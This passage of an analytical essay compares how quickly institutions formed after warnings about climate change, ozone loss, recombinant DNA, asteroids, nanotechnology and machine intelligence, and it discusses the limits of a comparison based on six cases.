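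The table's "yes" for the ozone mechanism also overstates how settled the science was. Chemists understood the two reactions, but they kept revising their estimates of the total ozone loss. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Charney's range for warming hardly changed over a much longer period, yet governments limited CFCs first.

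For recombinant DNA, the doubtful entry is the "yes" for having a discipline. Molecular biologists had laboratories, journals and generous funding, but many knew little about disease. At Asilomar, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which members of one expert panel had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. The entry is still "yes" because molecular biologists could run the experiments that would settle the question of risk, and NIH would pay for them.

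The delays also depend on which dates are chosen. If the ozone count stopped at 1977, when the UN Environment Programme founded a committee to coordinate assessments, the delay would be only three years. The 1980 asteroid paper was about the distant past and contained no proposal to search the sky. Counting from NASA's workshop a year later would shorten the asteroid delay to 17 years, which would not change anything important.

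### Reading down the columns

A calculable mechanism was not necessary, since the biologists got their rules faster than anyone without a way to calculate the danger. Grace found that they relied on intuition and speculation, and probably lacked the several kinds of expertise the question needed. One working group estimated how likely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become dangerous, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb the estimates. NASA took 18 years even though the energy of an asteroid is the easiest number in the table to compute, so a good calculation did not bring a fast response either.

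Two of the four risks that got an institution had no measured trend either. Recombinant DNA was too new to have one. Asteroids strike at a roughly constant rate, with an impact by a 1 km object about once every 500,000 years, so the danger in 1998 was the same as in 1980. But astronomers could offer a job that could be finished, which officials find attractive. Each large asteroid they found and tracked was one fewer to worry about, and NASA could report what share of the total it had found.

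Measurements also depend on what people expect to find. American and Japanese satellites had failed to report the ozone hole because their computers automatically rejected readings far below the models' predictions. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter in the collection of 14 hazards, describes how British officials kept citing the absence of evidence that mad cow disease was dangerous, although nobody was looking for any. When no trend has been found, disbelief in the risk may therefore be a cause of that as well as a result.

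Distance from the product fits five of the six cases. Recombinant DNA is a large exception, because the people who called for the moratorium were stopping their own most exciting experiments. But candour was easier for them than for AI researchers. They were likely to be the first people infected if something went wrong, and they had to give up only some experiments for a few months. They also had reason to fear the consequences of doing nothing. On the third evening at Asilomar, a lawyer described how courts might hold them liable for an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson reports that the scientists then became more determined to reach an agreement of their own.

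Experts reviewed all six risks, so an official assessment does not by itself explain why only some of them led to institutions. The experts' conclusions do match the outcome, since the panels on climate, ozone, recombinant DNA and asteroids accepted that the danger was real, while those on nanotechnology and, until 2023, machine intelligence set it aside. But accepting the danger is already a large step towards creating an institution, so it needs explaining as much as the institution does. The two unworried groups gave much the same reason for their advice, which was that nobody could build the machine in question or would be able to for a long time.

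### Whether the hazard already existed

That reason suggests that the column on existence matters. In 1957 people were already burning coal, in 1974 they were already spraying CFCs, and asteroids had been crossing the Earth's orbit for billions of years. All three risks led to an institution within 31 years. The machines Wiener and Drexler warned about did not exist at the time, and those two warnings had the longest waits.

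Recombinant DNA is a test of this pattern. The dangerous organisms did not exist in 1974, and as far as anyone knows they never have, yet they drew the fastest response of all. The existence of the organisms therefore explains very little. But the technique existed, and any competent laboratory could have started a risky experiment immediately. Grace found that every category in the Asilomar recommendations seems to have covered experiments that were already feasible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The factor is better described as whether people could already do the thing that might cause harm, since nobody could build assemblers or machines that outthink people.

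Grace's study gives this reading some independent support. She asked whether efforts to prepare for advanced AI were unrealistically ambitious, and after talking to a sceptical grant adviser she picked six features that seemed to make them so. They included novelty, a lack of concern among leading scientists, and action 15 years or more before the expected danger. Asilomar resembled AI on several of the six but differed most on timing, because its participants were dealing with immediate risks. Grace did not choose the features to test whether it matters that a danger already exists, and she did the study years before governments did anything about AI.

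All four risks with an institution also had a sponsoring discipline, and the other two risks did not. This factor therefore separates the six cases as cleanly as whether the thing feared already existed. The effects of the two factors are hard to distinguish, because a science usually needs something to study. Astronomers could photograph asteroids, and chemists could put CFCs in a flask, but nobody could run an experiment on an assembler. The best evidence that existence matters more comes from the recent history of AI. Governments founded their safety institutes in 2023, a year after millions of people had begun talking to a machine, when the field that studied the danger was still small.

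Even this evidence has a flaw, since Wiener had warned about a machine that could escape human control, and ChatGPT could not. If the pattern requires the dangerous machine itself to exist, it fails for AI, its most important case, because governments acted before that machine existed. The pattern holds only if an early, harmless version of the dangerous thing is enough to make officials take the danger seriously.

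Officials can ignore a hazard even when it is already killing people. The European Environment Agency's collection covers hazards that people were already living with, and effective action often came decades after the first credible warning, sometimes more than a century. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 or ban the last common type until 1999. Harremoës and colleagues conclude that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. They measure the delay until action reduces the harm, which usually takes longer than founding a body, so their delays are not directly comparable with those in the table.

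The delays among the four ranged from a few months to 31 years, which existence can't explain either. The number of people who had to change their behaviour fits better. NIH could bind most American biologists by adding a condition to their grants. A few dozen companies made CFCs, and Benedick recalls that so many American shoppers gave up CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978 that the market collapsed before any regulation. Limits on carbon dioxide would affect everyone. Asteroids don't fit this pattern. A search needed only a few million dollars a year and hardly anyone opposed it, but the delay was still 18 years, perhaps because no living person had seen a large impact until the one on Jupiter.

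### Limits of the comparison

Six cases are too few to test six factors. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and the table contains at most six of them. Some matches could also be accidents. If coin tosses had decided every entry, any one factor would have a 1 in 64 chance of being present in the four quicker cases and absent in the two slow ones, and there would be about a 9% chance that at least one of the six factors fit that pattern.

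The risk of a false match grows when the entries are debatable. If two of the six entries for each factor could go either way, and the person filling in the table settles them in favour of the theory, the chance that at least one factor fits rises from 9% to 32%. Anyone who codes these cases today also knows how they ended. They may decide that recombinant DNA "existed" because the biologists acted quickly, while somebody who had never heard of Asilomar might have written "no". Grace reduced this problem by choosing her features before she judged the case, but she studied only one case. MIRI, which published her work, notes in *New report* (2015) that nobody had separately vetted the conclusions.

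The choice of cases matters as much, because all six are famous and forgotten warnings might show a different pattern. The most useful addition would be a hazard that did not yet exist but got an official body at once. The atomic bomb comes close. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that uranium might make possible "extremely powerful bombs of a new type", and by late October a government committee had met to discuss it. The letter was private, and it led to a project to build the bomb before it led to any controls. But it shows that officials can act within weeks on a weapon nobody has made, at least when physicists can explain how it would work and an enemy might build it first.

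Finally, the six histories are not independent, because earlier ones influenced later ones. The Vienna Convention gave the scientists who met at Villach later in 1985 a model for a climate treaty. In the summer of 1987 Benedick recommended an international body to assess climate change, similar to what governments were doing for ozone, although the WMO's council had already asked for one. Canada and France modelled their AI panel on the IPCC, and in 2017 AI researchers went to Asilomar itself to draw up principles for their field. Each success made the next institution easier to imagine, so people who gave later warnings had an advantage that Revelle and Wiener lacked.
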